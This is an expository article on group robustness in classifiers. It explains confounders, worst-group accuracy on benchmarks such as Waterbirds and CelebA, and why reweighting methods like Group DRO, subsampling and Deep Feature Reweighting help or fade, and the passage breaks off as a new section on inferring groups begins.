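# Group robustness without group labels: where reweighting methods such as Deep Feature Reweighting reach their limits

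## Confounders, groups and worst-group accuracy

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "landbird" or "waterbird" for a photograph, or "toxic" or "not toxic" for an online comment. Most classifiers today are neural networks, trained by adjusting their parameters until their outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. Training does not specify which properties of the input should decide the output. If most waterbirds in the training photographs sit on water, a model can get most labels right from the water alone, and it will then misclassify a duck in a forest. Research on group robustness aims to build classifiers that stay accurate on every part of the data, including the parts where relying on such a cue gives the wrong answer.

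The core feature is the one that makes the label right, in this case the bird. A confounder is a feature that accompanies the label in the training data but does not make it right, in this case the background. (In causal statistics the word has a narrower meaning, a common cause of two variables; writers on classifiers often use it loosely.)

Several research communities have worked on this problem under different names. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) brings together work on "shortcuts", "spurious correlations", "confounders" and "Clever Hans behaviour". Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but relied on his questioners' facial expressions, and he failed when he could not see their faces. Other work, such as *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023), uses the term "subpopulation shift" because the proportions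 of the subpopulations change between training and use. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, complain that researchers mostly cite work from their own community, although all of them pursue the same goal. To show why that goal matters in practice, they describe a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that based its predictions on hospital-specific markers, which correlated with how common pneumonia was at each hospital.

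### Waterbirds and its four groups

The standard example is a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of an existing collection of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95 percent of the birds in each class have the matching background and 5 percent have the other.

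A group consists of all examples that share the same class and the same value of each confounder considered. Two classes and two backgrounds make four groups, and each additional two-valued confounder doubles the number. A group label records which group an example belongs to. Reweighting methods such as Group DRO and Deep Feature Reweighting need these labels for at least part of the data. The minority groups are those with few training examples, here landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. The counts below come from *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024). The last column gives the accuracy of a hypothetical model that answers "landbird" for land backgrounds and "waterbird" for water backgrounds.

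| Group | Training images | Share | Background-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% |

Two widely used papers swap landbirds and waterbirds when they report these numbers: *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) and *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022). According to the dataset's creators, the smallest group, with 56 images, is waterbirds on land.

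The background-only model classifies 4,555 of the 4,795 images correctly, an accuracy of 95.0 percent. Two other measures reveal how badly it does on some groups. Worst-group accuracy (WGA) is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, here 0 percent. Average group accuracy (AGA) is the unweighted mean of the group accuracies, here 50 percent. AGA penalizes failure on a single group less than WGA does. A model that is perfect on three groups and always wrong on the fourth has an AGA of 75 percent and a WGA of 0.

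Real networks fall between these extremes. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, on Waterbirds until it fitted the training images perfectly. Its average test accuracy was 97.3 percent and its WGA was 60.0 percent. The average differs from an AGA because it weights each group's accuracy by the group's share of the training data. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so the researchers used this weighting to estimate the average accuracy on a test set with the same mix of groups as the training data.

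WGA is noisier than average accuracy because it is measured on a single group, often a small one. It also depends heavily on how training is tuned. Idrissi and colleagues reached a WGA of 85.5 percent on Waterbirds with ordinary training, but they chose the settings and the stopping point using validation data with group labels. A WGA figure for ordinary training is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the tuning procedure.

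### The other benchmarks

Four more datasets recur in the literature.

- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities; the task is to tell blond hair from other hair, the confounder is gender, and the smallest group is 1,387 blond men among 162,770 training images.
- CivilComments contains comments from online forums; the task is to detect toxic ones, and the confounder is the mention of an identity such as female, black or Muslim, which some studies merge into one yes-or-no attribute and others keep apart.
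- MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences; the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the confounder is a negation word such as "never" in the second sentence.
- Camelyon17 contains microscope images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals; the task is to detect tumour, and the hospital, whose staining and scanning leave visible traces, can act as the confounder.

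Ordinary training leaves a gap between average accuracy and WGA on these datasets too. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 94.8 percent and a WGA of 41.1 percent on CelebA, and 82.5 and 65.7 percent on MultiNLI. The CelebA test set has only 180 blond men, so one photograph changes the accuracy on that group by more than half a percentage point.

The confounders differ in strength. On Waterbirds, the more likely class depends on the background. On CelebA, 24 percent of the women and 2 percent of the men are blond, so "not blond" is the better guess for both, and a model that used only gender would do no better than one that always predicted "not blond". Blond men are hard to classify partly because blond hair is the rarer class. Idrissi and colleagues found that large class imbalance and large group imbalance go together in three of the four datasets they examined,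 with MultiNLI the exception. A method that helps on CelebA may therefore have corrected the class imbalance more than the confounding. Some Waterbirds labels are wrong, and LaBonte and colleagues follow the usual practice of reporting results on the uncorrected version. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) still evaluates on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI.

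### Why the average loss favours the background

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It searches for the parameters θ with the lowest average loss over the n training examples,

θ_ERM = argmin_θ (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ),

where the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the model's output for the input xᵢ departs from the label yᵢ. On Waterbirds one can sort the terms of this sum by group. Writing L for the mean loss within a group, the average loss is

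0.730 L(landbird, land) + 0.038 L(landbird, water) + 0.012 L(waterbird, land) + 0.220 L(waterbird, water).

Reducing the mean loss for waterbirds on land by 1 lowers the overall average loss by only 0.012, the same as reducing the mean loss for landbirds on land by 0.016.

Suppose a second model uses only the bird and misclassifies 6 percent of the images in every group. Its WGA is 94 percent, compared with 0 for the background-only model. But its average accuracy is also 94 percent, one point below the background-only model's, so choosing by average accuracy would favor the model that is always wrong on two groups. ERM is working as designed here. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for regression, a trade-off between a model's dependence on the confounder and its test loss, which implies that the dependence can improve predictions as long as the new data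 resemble the training data.

Training tends to favour whichever predictive feature is easier to learn, a tendency known as simplicity bias, even though a model could use both features and rely on the bird when the background misleads. The experiments in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) isolate this bias with data in which a simple and a complex feature predict the label equally well. In one dataset, each input joins a handwritten digit (the simple feature) to a small colour photograph (the complex one), and either half is enough to classify the input perfectly. Randomising the complex feature did not stop the trained networks from separating the classes perfectly, but randomising the simple one reduced their performance to chance.

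That result concerns an extreme case, in which the simple feature always predicts the label. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment on joined images, with the digit as the confounder. When the correlation between digit and label was 100 percent, WGA was 0 percent. At 99 and 95 percent, the networks learned the core feature well. Simplicity bias thus makes the confounder dominate but does not necessarily prevent networks from learning the core feature, and even a few examples that break the correlation make a difference.

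Idrissi and colleagues give a small example of how the speed of learning affects which feature a classifier relies on. Their linear classifier receives a core feature that almost perfectly separates the classes, a confounder whose correlation with the class is only 0.8, and 1,200 columns of random noise. They multiply the confounder by 4 but not the core feature. Larger inputs produce larger updates during training, so the classifier learns the confounder much faster. ERM produces a model that relies mainly on the confounder, although the core feature alone would have sufficed, and that uses the noise to fit the examples where the confounder doesn't match the class.

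### Perfect on the training set, wrong on new examples

This use of noise explains how a network can classify every minority example correctly in training and still fail on new ones. Once a model uses the background, most of its remaining loss comes from images whose background suggests the wrong class. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right class. If a model makes the best possible predictions from the background alone, the 240 minority images in Waterbirds account for about 72 percent of its cross-entropy. With further training, the model can reduce the remaining loss by learning what distinguishes the birds or by memorising the 240 images individually.

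Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, analyse memorisation in a linear model. Each input has a core feature, a confounder and N noise features, with N much larger than the number of training examples. The weights on the noise features are a weighted sum of the training examples' own noise vectors,

w_noise = Σᵢ αᵢ x_noise,ᵢ.

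Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so a large αᵢ changes the output for example i and for practically no other input. In this sense, the model memorises the example. A new waterbird on land has its own noise vector, nearly orthogonal to all the stored ones, so the noise term contributes almost nothing to its classification. The model therefore relies on the background and predicts "landbird". In a photograph, the exact arrangement of some branches or a patch of glare could serve as the noise.

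Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues hypothesise that training ends in this solution, even though others fit the data equally well, because large models are biased towards memorising as few examples as possible. On Waterbirds, a model that relies on the background has to memorise the 240 images in the minority groups. A model that relies on the bird has to memorise every image in which the bird is hard to recognise, whatever its group, which comes to 288 images at the 6 percent error rate supposed above. Relying on the background requires less memorisation whenever the minority groups are small and the confounder is easier to read than the core feature.

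For the linear model, they base a proof on this count. Gradient descent on this model converges in direction to the solution with the smallest weights that fits all the data. A solution that uses only the confounder can fit the data with weights whose squared size grows only with the number of minority examples, whereas for one that uses only the core feature it grows with the number of all examples. With enough noise features, the error on the worst group is then at least two thirds, which is worse than guessing. The theorem assumes that more than 99.9 percent of the examples belong to the majority groups, far more than on Waterbirds, so for real networks the account rests on experiments, which support it. In simulations with extra weight on the minority groups, larger models did worse on the worst group, and the effect disappeared when noise replaced the confounder or all groups were equally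 large. Consistent with this account, the real networks of Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues classified at least 99.9 percent of the training examples correctly in every group on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, including the group on which they later did worst.

A network can have a low WGA even if it has learned the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues used ERM to train a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on a version of Waterbirds with the usual 95 percent correlation. Its WGA was 73.8 percent on the ordinary test images but 93.7 percent when the birds were shown against a plain grey background, close to the 95.5 percent of a network trained on such grey-background images. For a network trained without minority examples, WGA rose from 38.4 to 94 percent. Both networks had learned to recognise the birds, but on ordinary photographs the background outweighed the bird in the final layer,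 which combines the learned features into a prediction.

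## Reweighting with known groups: Group DRO and Deep Feature Reweighting

If a network recognises the bird but gives more weight to the background, making the minority examples count for more could correct this without new data. The classical method, known as importance weighting or upweighting, multiplies the loss of each training example by the inverse of its group's share of the training set. On Waterbirds, a landbird on land counts 1.4 times and a waterbird on land about 86 times, so that all four groups contribute equally to the total loss. The method needs a group label for every training example, but none at test time.

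Having each group contribute equally to training does not produce equal accuracy, because some groups are harder to learn than others. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) therefore adjusts the weights during training according to the model's current loss on each group. Later work compares against the version that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues developed for large neural networks.

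### The min-max objective and its algorithm

Let L_g(θ) be the mean training loss in group g. Group DRO searches for the parameters with the lowest loss on the worst group,

θ_DRO = argmin_θ max_g L_g(θ).

An equivalent form introduces a weight q_g for each group, with all weights non-negative and summing to 1:

min_θ max_q Σ_g q_g L_g(θ).

The two forms agree because a weighted mean cannot exceed its largest term, so the inner maximum puts all the weight on the worst group. The second form also shows that the objective protects against every test set that mixes the same groups in different proportions. Other versions of DRO guard against any distribution close to the training data, including implausible ones, which can make the models too pessimistic. Group labels narrow the range to shifts that someone has reason to expect, but the objective does not protect a group that nobody has defined.

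An algorithm could move all the weight to the worst group at every step, but Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues found an earlier method of this kind unstable in some settings. Theirs shifts the weights gradually. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, write the update in terms of the mean loss of each group:

q_g ← q_g exp(η_q L_g(θ)) / Σ_h q_h exp(η_q L_h(θ)).

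The step size η_q controls how fast the weights react. The model then takes an ordinary gradient step on the reweighted loss,

θ ← θ − η_θ Σ_g q_g ∇L_g(θ).

In practice, each step uses a small batch of training examples, and the extra bookkeeping adds less than 5 percent to the running time. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex, the error after T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The proof doesn't apply to neural networks, whose loss is not convex, so the evidence for them comes from experiments.

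The table below follows two updates with invented losses and a deliberately large step size, η_q = 1.

| Group | Initial weight | First loss | New weight | Second loss | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.250 | 0.1 | 0.120 | 0.2 | 0.073 |
| Landbird on water | 0.250 | 0.6 | 0.197 | 0.5 | 0.162 |
| Waterbird on land | 0.250 | 1.6 | 0.537 | 0.9 | 0.657 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.250 | 0.3 | 0.146 | 0.4 | 0.109 |

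For waterbirds on land, the first update multiplies the weight by e^1.6 = 4.95. The initial weights are equal and the four exponentials sum to 9.23, so the new weight is 4.95/9.23 = 0.537. The next model step gives this group about 46 times the influence it has under ERM, where its weight is its share of the data, 0.012. If that step lowers the group's loss to 0.9 and slightly raises the loss on the two majority groups, the second update multiplies 0.537 by e^0.9, which gives 0.657 after renormalisation. The weight keeps rising although the loss has almost halved, because the group still has the highest loss. It starts to fall only when the group's exponentiated loss drops below the weighted mean over all groups. When all groups have the same loss, the weights stop changing.

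The algorithm sees only training losses, and small groups have a larger gap between training and test performance. In one Waterbirds model, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group and by 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues therefore add a term that depends on the number n_g of training examples in the group:

θ_adj = argmin_θ max_g { L_g(θ) + C/√n_g }.

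The constant C has to be tuned, and C = 2 gave the best validation result on Waterbirds. This value adds 0.27 to the loss of waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of landbirds on land, which would raise the weight in the example from 0.537 to 0.580. The adjustment raised WGA on Waterbirds from 84.6 to 90.5 percent, while average accuracy fell from 96.6 to 93.7 percent. On CelebA, WGA rose by only 1.1 points. With C = 4, the small groups did better at the expense of the large ones. The same term would have no effect in ERM, because adding a constant to the average loss does not change which parameters minimize it.

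Group DRO's adaptive weights also did better than the fixed weights used in importance weighting. With the penalty and stopping point tuned for each method, Group DRO reached a WGA of 91.4 percent on Waterbirds, 88.9 on CelebA and 77.7 on MultiNLI, compared with 88.0, 83.3 and 64.8 for importance weighting. On MultiNLI, importance weighting did worse than ERM, apparently because it overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others. Better fixed weights would not necessarily close the gap. For convex losses, some set of fixed weights always leads to the Group DRO solution, but Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues construct a non-convex case with two data points where none does. The lowest possible worst-case loss in that case is 0.6, but every fixed weighting has its minimum at a point where the worst-case loss is 1.0.

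Training with somewhat inaccurate group definitions can still improve WGA over ERM. In one CelebA experiment, the researchers replaced gender with the related attribute "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, which produced 64 groups. Training with these groups gave a WGA of 78.9 percent on the original four groups, compared with 86.7 percent when training with the correct groups and 37.8 percent with ERM.

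### Why loss weights fade

All these successes depend on training that does not fit the data perfectly. With the usual settings, the networks fit nearly every training example, and Group DRO clearly beat ERM only on Waterbirds, where its WGA was 76.9 percent compared with 60.0 percent for ERM.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, had already found the same effect with weights on classes instead of groups. They trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs and varied the relative weight of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, no clear relation remained. Networks trained with different weights agreed on 82 percent of test labels, about as much as networks that differed only in their random starting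 point, which agreed on 78 percent, although the first figure compares majority votes over nine runs, which smooths out some disagreement. The influence of the weights also faded when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5 percent of the training labels, so the network only has to be able to separate the training examples for this to happen, even if the classes themselves are not truly separable.

A small invented example shows the mechanism. The training set consists of three landbirds and one waterbird, all on land. Each input contains a background value of 1, a core value of +1/4 for a landbird or −1/4 for a waterbird, and a noise value of 1 in a position of its own, where all other images have 0. The target y is +1 for a landbird and −1 for a waterbird. A linear model with squared loss starts with all parameters at zero, and example i has weight qᵢ. Each step of gradient descent is then

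θ ← θ + η Σᵢ qᵢ (yᵢ − θ·xᵢ) xᵢ.

Every step adds multiples of the four training inputs, so θ is always a combination of these inputs with four coefficients. A perfect fit requires θ·xᵢ = yᵢ for all four examples, which gives four equations for four coefficients and exactly one solution. The weights qᵢ do not appear in these equations, so they affect the path and speed of training but not its endpoint.

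In this example, the endpoint has a parameter of 1/3 for the background and 2/3 for the core value. For a new waterbird on land, whose noise position did not appear in training, the output is 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6, and the model predicts "landbird". Weighting the one training waterbird a hundred times as heavily as each landbird would not change this result. The model has fitted the training waterbird through its noise value, which is consistent with the account of memorisation by Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues.

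Zhai and colleagues prove this for linear models with linearly independent training inputs, under any scheme whose example weights settle at positive values. In their illustration with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, ERM, importance weighting and Group DRO all converged to the same parameters. They also show that, for wide enough networks trained with the squared loss, a reweighted model and an ERM model with the same starting parameters come to produce arbitrarily close outputs on every test input.

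Cross-entropy needs a separate argument because it never reaches zero at finite parameters. Once a model separates the training data, further training keeps enlarging the parameters, and the loss on an example behaves roughly like e^(−m), where the margin m measures how decisively the model gets the example right. Multiplying the loss by a weight q gives q e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln q)), so a weight of 100 is equivalent to reducing the margin by ln 100, or about 4.6. That reduction matters when margins are small but becomes negligible as they grow without limit, so a linear model ends up with the direction that maximises the smallest margin, whatever the weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, give a formal account that also covers weights optimised during training. Zhai and colleagues suggest, as a possible remedy, a loss that declines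 as a power of the margin instead of exponentially, because the weights then continue to influence the final direction in a linear classifier.

These theorems concern linear models or extremely wide networks after very long training, and real networks can deviate from them. Byrd and Lipton found that residual networks, the family that includes ResNet-50, still responded to class weights after 1,000 passes. The response disappeared when they removed batch normalisation, a step that rescales the activations inside the network. They could not identify the mechanism, but this continued response may help explain the gain on Waterbirds under ordinary settings. They also needed more than 100 passes to stabilise the predictions of a language model that practitioners normally fine-tune for three or four. The title of the paper by Zhai and colleagues is broader than their proofs, which rule out an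 advantage at the end of training but not earlier.

Model size has a similar effect to training time. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks of increasing width on CelebA with importance weights for the groups. The narrowest network misclassified 12.4 percent of the worst group's training examples and 25.6 percent of its test examples. The widest networks made no training errors, but their test error on the worst group exceeded 60 percent. On Waterbirds, they fitted linear classifiers to varying numbers of random features. Test error on the worst group was 26.6 percent with 90 features and at least 42.4 percent with enough features to fit all the training data. Average accuracy improved with size in both cases, so selecting a model by average accuracy alone would have favored a large one.

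### What regularisation and early stopping restore

Regularisation limits how closely a model fits its training data. An L2 penalty adds a multiple of the squared size of the parameters to the loss, while early stopping ends training before the fit is perfect. The first training step in the invented example shows why stopping early helps. If the waterbird has the same total weight as the three landbirds, their effects on the background parameter cancel, while their effects on the core parameter add up. The model then classifies the new waterbird correctly. Without weights, the three landbirds dominate the first step and the model misclassifies the new waterbird. A very strong L2 penalty leads to nearly the same parameter direction as the first step, so the weights matter there too, however long training lasts.

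Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues tested both remedies. They raised the L2 penalty from its usual value of 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. For early stopping, they trained for one pass over the image datasets and three over MultiNLI. The table gives training and test WGA in percent.

| Dataset and setting | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
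| Waterbirds, standard | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, standard | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, standard | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

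Regularisation on its own made ERM much worse on the two image datasets. When a model cannot fit every training example, ERM concentrates the errors in the minority groups, where they add least to the average loss. Group DRO counters this by giving more weight to groups with high loss. Regularisation and group weighting only work in combination, because regularisation forces a trade-off between examples and the weights determine which groups it favours.

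Regularisation changes little if it leaves the training fit almost intact. Zhai and colleagues show for wide networks with the squared loss that if the regularised model has a training loss below ε, its outputs differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most the order of √ε. The kind of regularisation also matters. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, an L2 penalty restored part of the effect of the weights, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues tried seven strengths of L2 penalty on MultiNLI and found no benefit from any of them.

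Byrd and Lipton object that if a weight's effect depends on the penalty and the stopping point, the weight no longer has a fixed meaning, and theory offers no rule for setting the three together. Researchers choose them by trial and error on validation data with group labels. The Waterbirds validation set splits each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds, which makes this choice easier than it would be with data as skewed as the training set. Zhai and colleagues add that in broader comparisons on real applications, reweighting methods mostly failed to beat ERM significantly, even with early stopping.

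### Subsampling as the plain baseline

Subsampling balances groups by discarding data. It keeps every example of the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each other group. This removes more than 95 percent of the training data on each of three benchmarks, leaving 4 × 56 = 224 of 4,795 images on Waterbirds, 5,548 of 162,770 images on CelebA, and 9,126 of 206,175 sentence pairs on MultiNLI.

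Weighting and subsampling are meant to produce the same balance, but subsampling changes which examples the network has to fit. In the invented example, dropping two of the three landbirds changes the equations for a perfect fit. The solution now has a background parameter of zero and a core parameter of 4/9, so the output for the new waterbird on land is −1/9, which classifies it correctly. This holds at the end of training, without regularisation. Relying on the background no longer reduces how much the network has to memorise, because the background indicates the right label for one of the two training images and the wrong label for the other.

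Experiments support this reasoning. Byrd and Lipton found that subsampling one class clearly changed their networks' predictions, and that compensating with loss weights did not undo the change. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues report that a large model trained on less than 5 percent of the data performed about as well, on average and on the worst group, as a small model trained on all of it with weights. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, compared ways of balancing groups over the course of training. Upweighting minority examples and drawing them more often both caused WGA to collapse on CelebA and CivilComments, whereas subsampling did not. Drawing examples more often is equivalent on average to weighting their loss, so similar results are expected from the two methods.

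Idrissi and colleagues found that simple balancing was competitive with the best methods of 2021, trained faster and needed no additional settings. They also concluded that group labels matter more for choosing the model than for training it. The accuracy lost by discarding data depends on the task. Kirichenko and colleagues list subsampling's WGA as 89.1 percent on Waterbirds and 85.6 percent on CelebA, a few points below Group DRO, but only 68.9 percent on MultiNLI, where Group DRO reached 77.7 percent.

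### Deep Feature Reweighting

Subsampling trains the whole network on very little data. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), introduced by Kirichenko and colleagues, trains most of the network on all the data and only the last layer on balanced data. It reweights the features the network has already learned rather than the training examples.

A typical classifier first turns an input x into a list of numbers φ(x), its representation, and then computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of these numbers, Wφ(x) + b. In the first stage of DFR, ERM trains the entire network on the ordinary training set, without group labels or balancing. The second stage discards W and b, keeps φ fixed and fits a new last layer from scratch on the reweighting set, in which all groups have the same size:

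min over W, b of (1/m) Σⱼ ℓ(Wφ(xⱼ) + b, yⱼ) + λ‖W‖₁.

Here m is the number of examples in the reweighting set, ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, and ‖W‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This is logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which tends to set many weights to exactly zero. Kirichenko and colleagues chose the penalty because the reweighting set is small compared with the number of features, and a last layer trained without it could fit the set using irrelevant features.

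The main version of DFR takes its reweighting set from the validation data and proceeds as follows.

1. Use half of the validation data to choose the penalty strength λ, the only setting to tune, and then return to the full validation set.
2. Keep all examples of the smallest group and draw the same number at random from every other group.
3. Fit a last layer to this balanced subset.
4. Repeat the draw and the fit ten times, and average the resulting weights.

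Each subset contains the same minority examples but a different selection from the larger groups, so the average uses more of the available data. Because the last layer is linear, averaging the weights is equivalent to averaging the class scores of the ten models. The result is a single last layer, which requires no extra computation at test time.

On balanced data, the background alone predicts the class no better than chance, so the new last layer gains little from using background features. DFR balances the data by subsampling, so it avoids relying on loss weights, whose effect can fade during training. The data should also be new to the network, because Kirichenko and colleagues found that retraining on held-out data worked significantly better than reusing the training set. This is probably because a last layer retrained on the training set could use the same features that the network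 used to memorise its minority examples.

### Testing for the core feature

DFR assumes that the representation already contains the core feature in a form that a linear layer can use. The grey-background experiment on Waterbirds supports this, since networks trained by ERM recognised the birds well once the misleading backgrounds were gone. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the class scores for a Waterbirds image are close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. If the two contributions add up, a new last layer can reduce the background's contribution without losing the bird's.

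That evidence doesn't show whether the network learned to recognize birds from the Waterbirds training or from the earlier pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The second test used a smaller network, a ResNet-20, and the joined images with a digit as the confounder. The core feature was a 7 or a 9 (a harder pair of digits), a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. After ERM training, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the representation on group-balanced data and measured its WGA on test images. This is essentially the second stage of DFR, used here to evaluate the representation.

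When the confounder agreed with the label in 95 or 99 percent of the training images, the logistic regression recovered the core feature almost as well as a network trained on the core feature alone. At 100 percent agreement, the networks' own WGA was zero, but the regression still recovered the core feature with high accuracy for the digits and the clothing. It did not for the cars and trucks, where the core feature is far more complex than the confounder. A perfect correlation can therefore suppress the core feature when the confounder is much simpler.

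### The original results

The table lists the worst-group accuracies, in percent, that Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2022. They drew the reweighting set for DFR from the validation data.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Subsampling | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | not given |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
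| DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

At the time, DFR matched the best methods available, and on Waterbirds and CivilComments it outperformed every other method in the comparison. It needed group labels only for the validation set, whereas Group DRO needed them for the whole training set as well. DFR's average accuracy was lower than ERM's by 3.9 points on Waterbirds and 4.0 on CelebA. Once the representations are available, fitting the last layer takes minutes on a single GPU, even for 1.2 million images.

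The comparison with Group DRO is slightly uneven because DFR fits parameters on validation examples that Group DRO uses only to select its settings. DFR therefore learns from additional minority examples, which on Waterbirds come from a set with much better group balance than the training data. Kirichenko and colleagues reasonably argue that anyone who has such examples should train on them, but the table then compares uses of data as well as algorithms. The difference on CelebA is also within the variation between DFR runs (standard deviation 1.1 points).

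### Why retraining the last layer works

Later studies reported gains from last-layer retraining even when the held-out data had the same group imbalance as the training set. This was puzzling because nothing in such data discourages reliance on the confounder. Hill and colleagues tried to explain the gains, but their experiments did not support their initial hypothesis.

The hypothesis was based on neural collapse, in which the representations of all training examples in a class converge to a single point during long training. The majority groups would largely determine where that point lies, which would bias the last layer. Held-out examples do not collapse, so retraining the last layer on them would let gradient descent find the maximum-margin solution, which under some conditions is also the best solution for the worst group.

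Experiments by Hill and colleagues supported neither part of this account. On all four standard benchmarks, they saw no strong evidence of collapse within the usual training time, and the measure of collapse did not approach zero even after more than three times as many steps. The retrained last layer had not converged to the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. The smallest margin in a group also correlated only weakly with test accuracy on that group, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.29 on Waterbirds and close to zero on CivilComments. The slow convergence suggests that ordinary training can stop far short of the endpoint described in the theorems about loss weights for cross-entropy.

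The remaining, simpler explanation is that retraining the last layer helps when the held-out set has better group balance than the training set. Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 independently in the two sets, keeping the amount of data constant. For a fair comparison, they added the held-out data to the ERM models' training data. Retraining brought significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced, and it did harm when the balance was worse. With the original group ratios and no class balancing, retraining on equally imbalanced data gave no clear improvement on any of the four datasets.

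They conclude that methods which retrain the last layer without group labels, either by inferring which examples belong to minority groups or by balancing the classes, succeed mainly because they indirectly improve the group balance. DFR balances the groups explicitly, so it is probably an upper limit for such methods. Equal group sizes are not always best. On MultiNLI, WGA declined as the ratio approached 1, and the best balance overrepresents the majority groups. The balancing method also mattered on CelebA, where DFR with subsampling consistently beat DFR with upsampling or loss weights.

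The study used standard benchmarks with three runs per setting, and repeating the experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA with a different architecture gave matching results. It explains when retraining helps, but not why ERM learns the core feature. Hill and colleagues call the assumption that ERM learns this feature the key one behind last-layer retraining, and note that it still lacks a substantial theoretical justification.

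### Retraining all layers

Training all layers on balanced data, instead of only the last, adds little on the standard benchmarks. Hill and colleagues found that a network with a retrained last layer reached a WGA very close to that of a whole network trained with the same group ratio, most clearly on CivilComments. The lower layers had evidently learned enough from imbalanced data.

Retraining the last layer worked less well when Kirichenko and colleagues tried to change a more basic preference, the tendency of networks trained on ImageNet to classify by texture rather than shape. On images where the two conflict, a standard ResNet-50 classified by shape in 21.4 percent of cases. Retraining its last layer on stylised images, which keep the shapes but remove the original textures, raised the share to 34.0 percent. Training the whole network on the stylised images raised it to 81.4 percent,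 but accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was only 60.3 percent, compared with 65.1 for the retrained last layer and 76.0 for the original network. When the training data combined both kinds of image, the two approaches were much closer, at 34.7 and 30.6 percent. Kirichenko and colleagues also cite follow-up work which found that the best layers to retrain depend on the type of shift between training and test data.

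In the extreme case, the representation φ(x) depends only on the background and carries no information about the core feature. Landbirds and waterbirds on land then have the same representations, so any last layer gives both the same answers. It misclassifies the same share of waterbirds as it classifies correctly among landbirds, so the two accuracies add up to 100 percent and WGA cannot exceed 50 percent. Neither a perfectly balanced reweighting set nor a better penalty can raise that limit. Among the experiments of Kirichenko and colleagues, the joined images of digits and vehicles come closest to this case. More often, the core feature will be present but faint, and the last layer has to amplify it together with noise, which requires a larger balanced set. If that is not enough, only training the lower layers on data where the confounder does not predict the label can help, and this brings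 back the risk that the network memorises the few such examples.

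## Inferring the groups from the model's own behaviour

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and DFR needs one for every example in its reweighting set. On CivilComments, this means marking each comment with all the identities it mentions. For many other datasets, nobody knows in advance which confounders to mark. But a model trained by ERM behaves differently on different groups. It makes more errors on minority examples, gives their correct class a lower probability, and may rely on different parts of the input.

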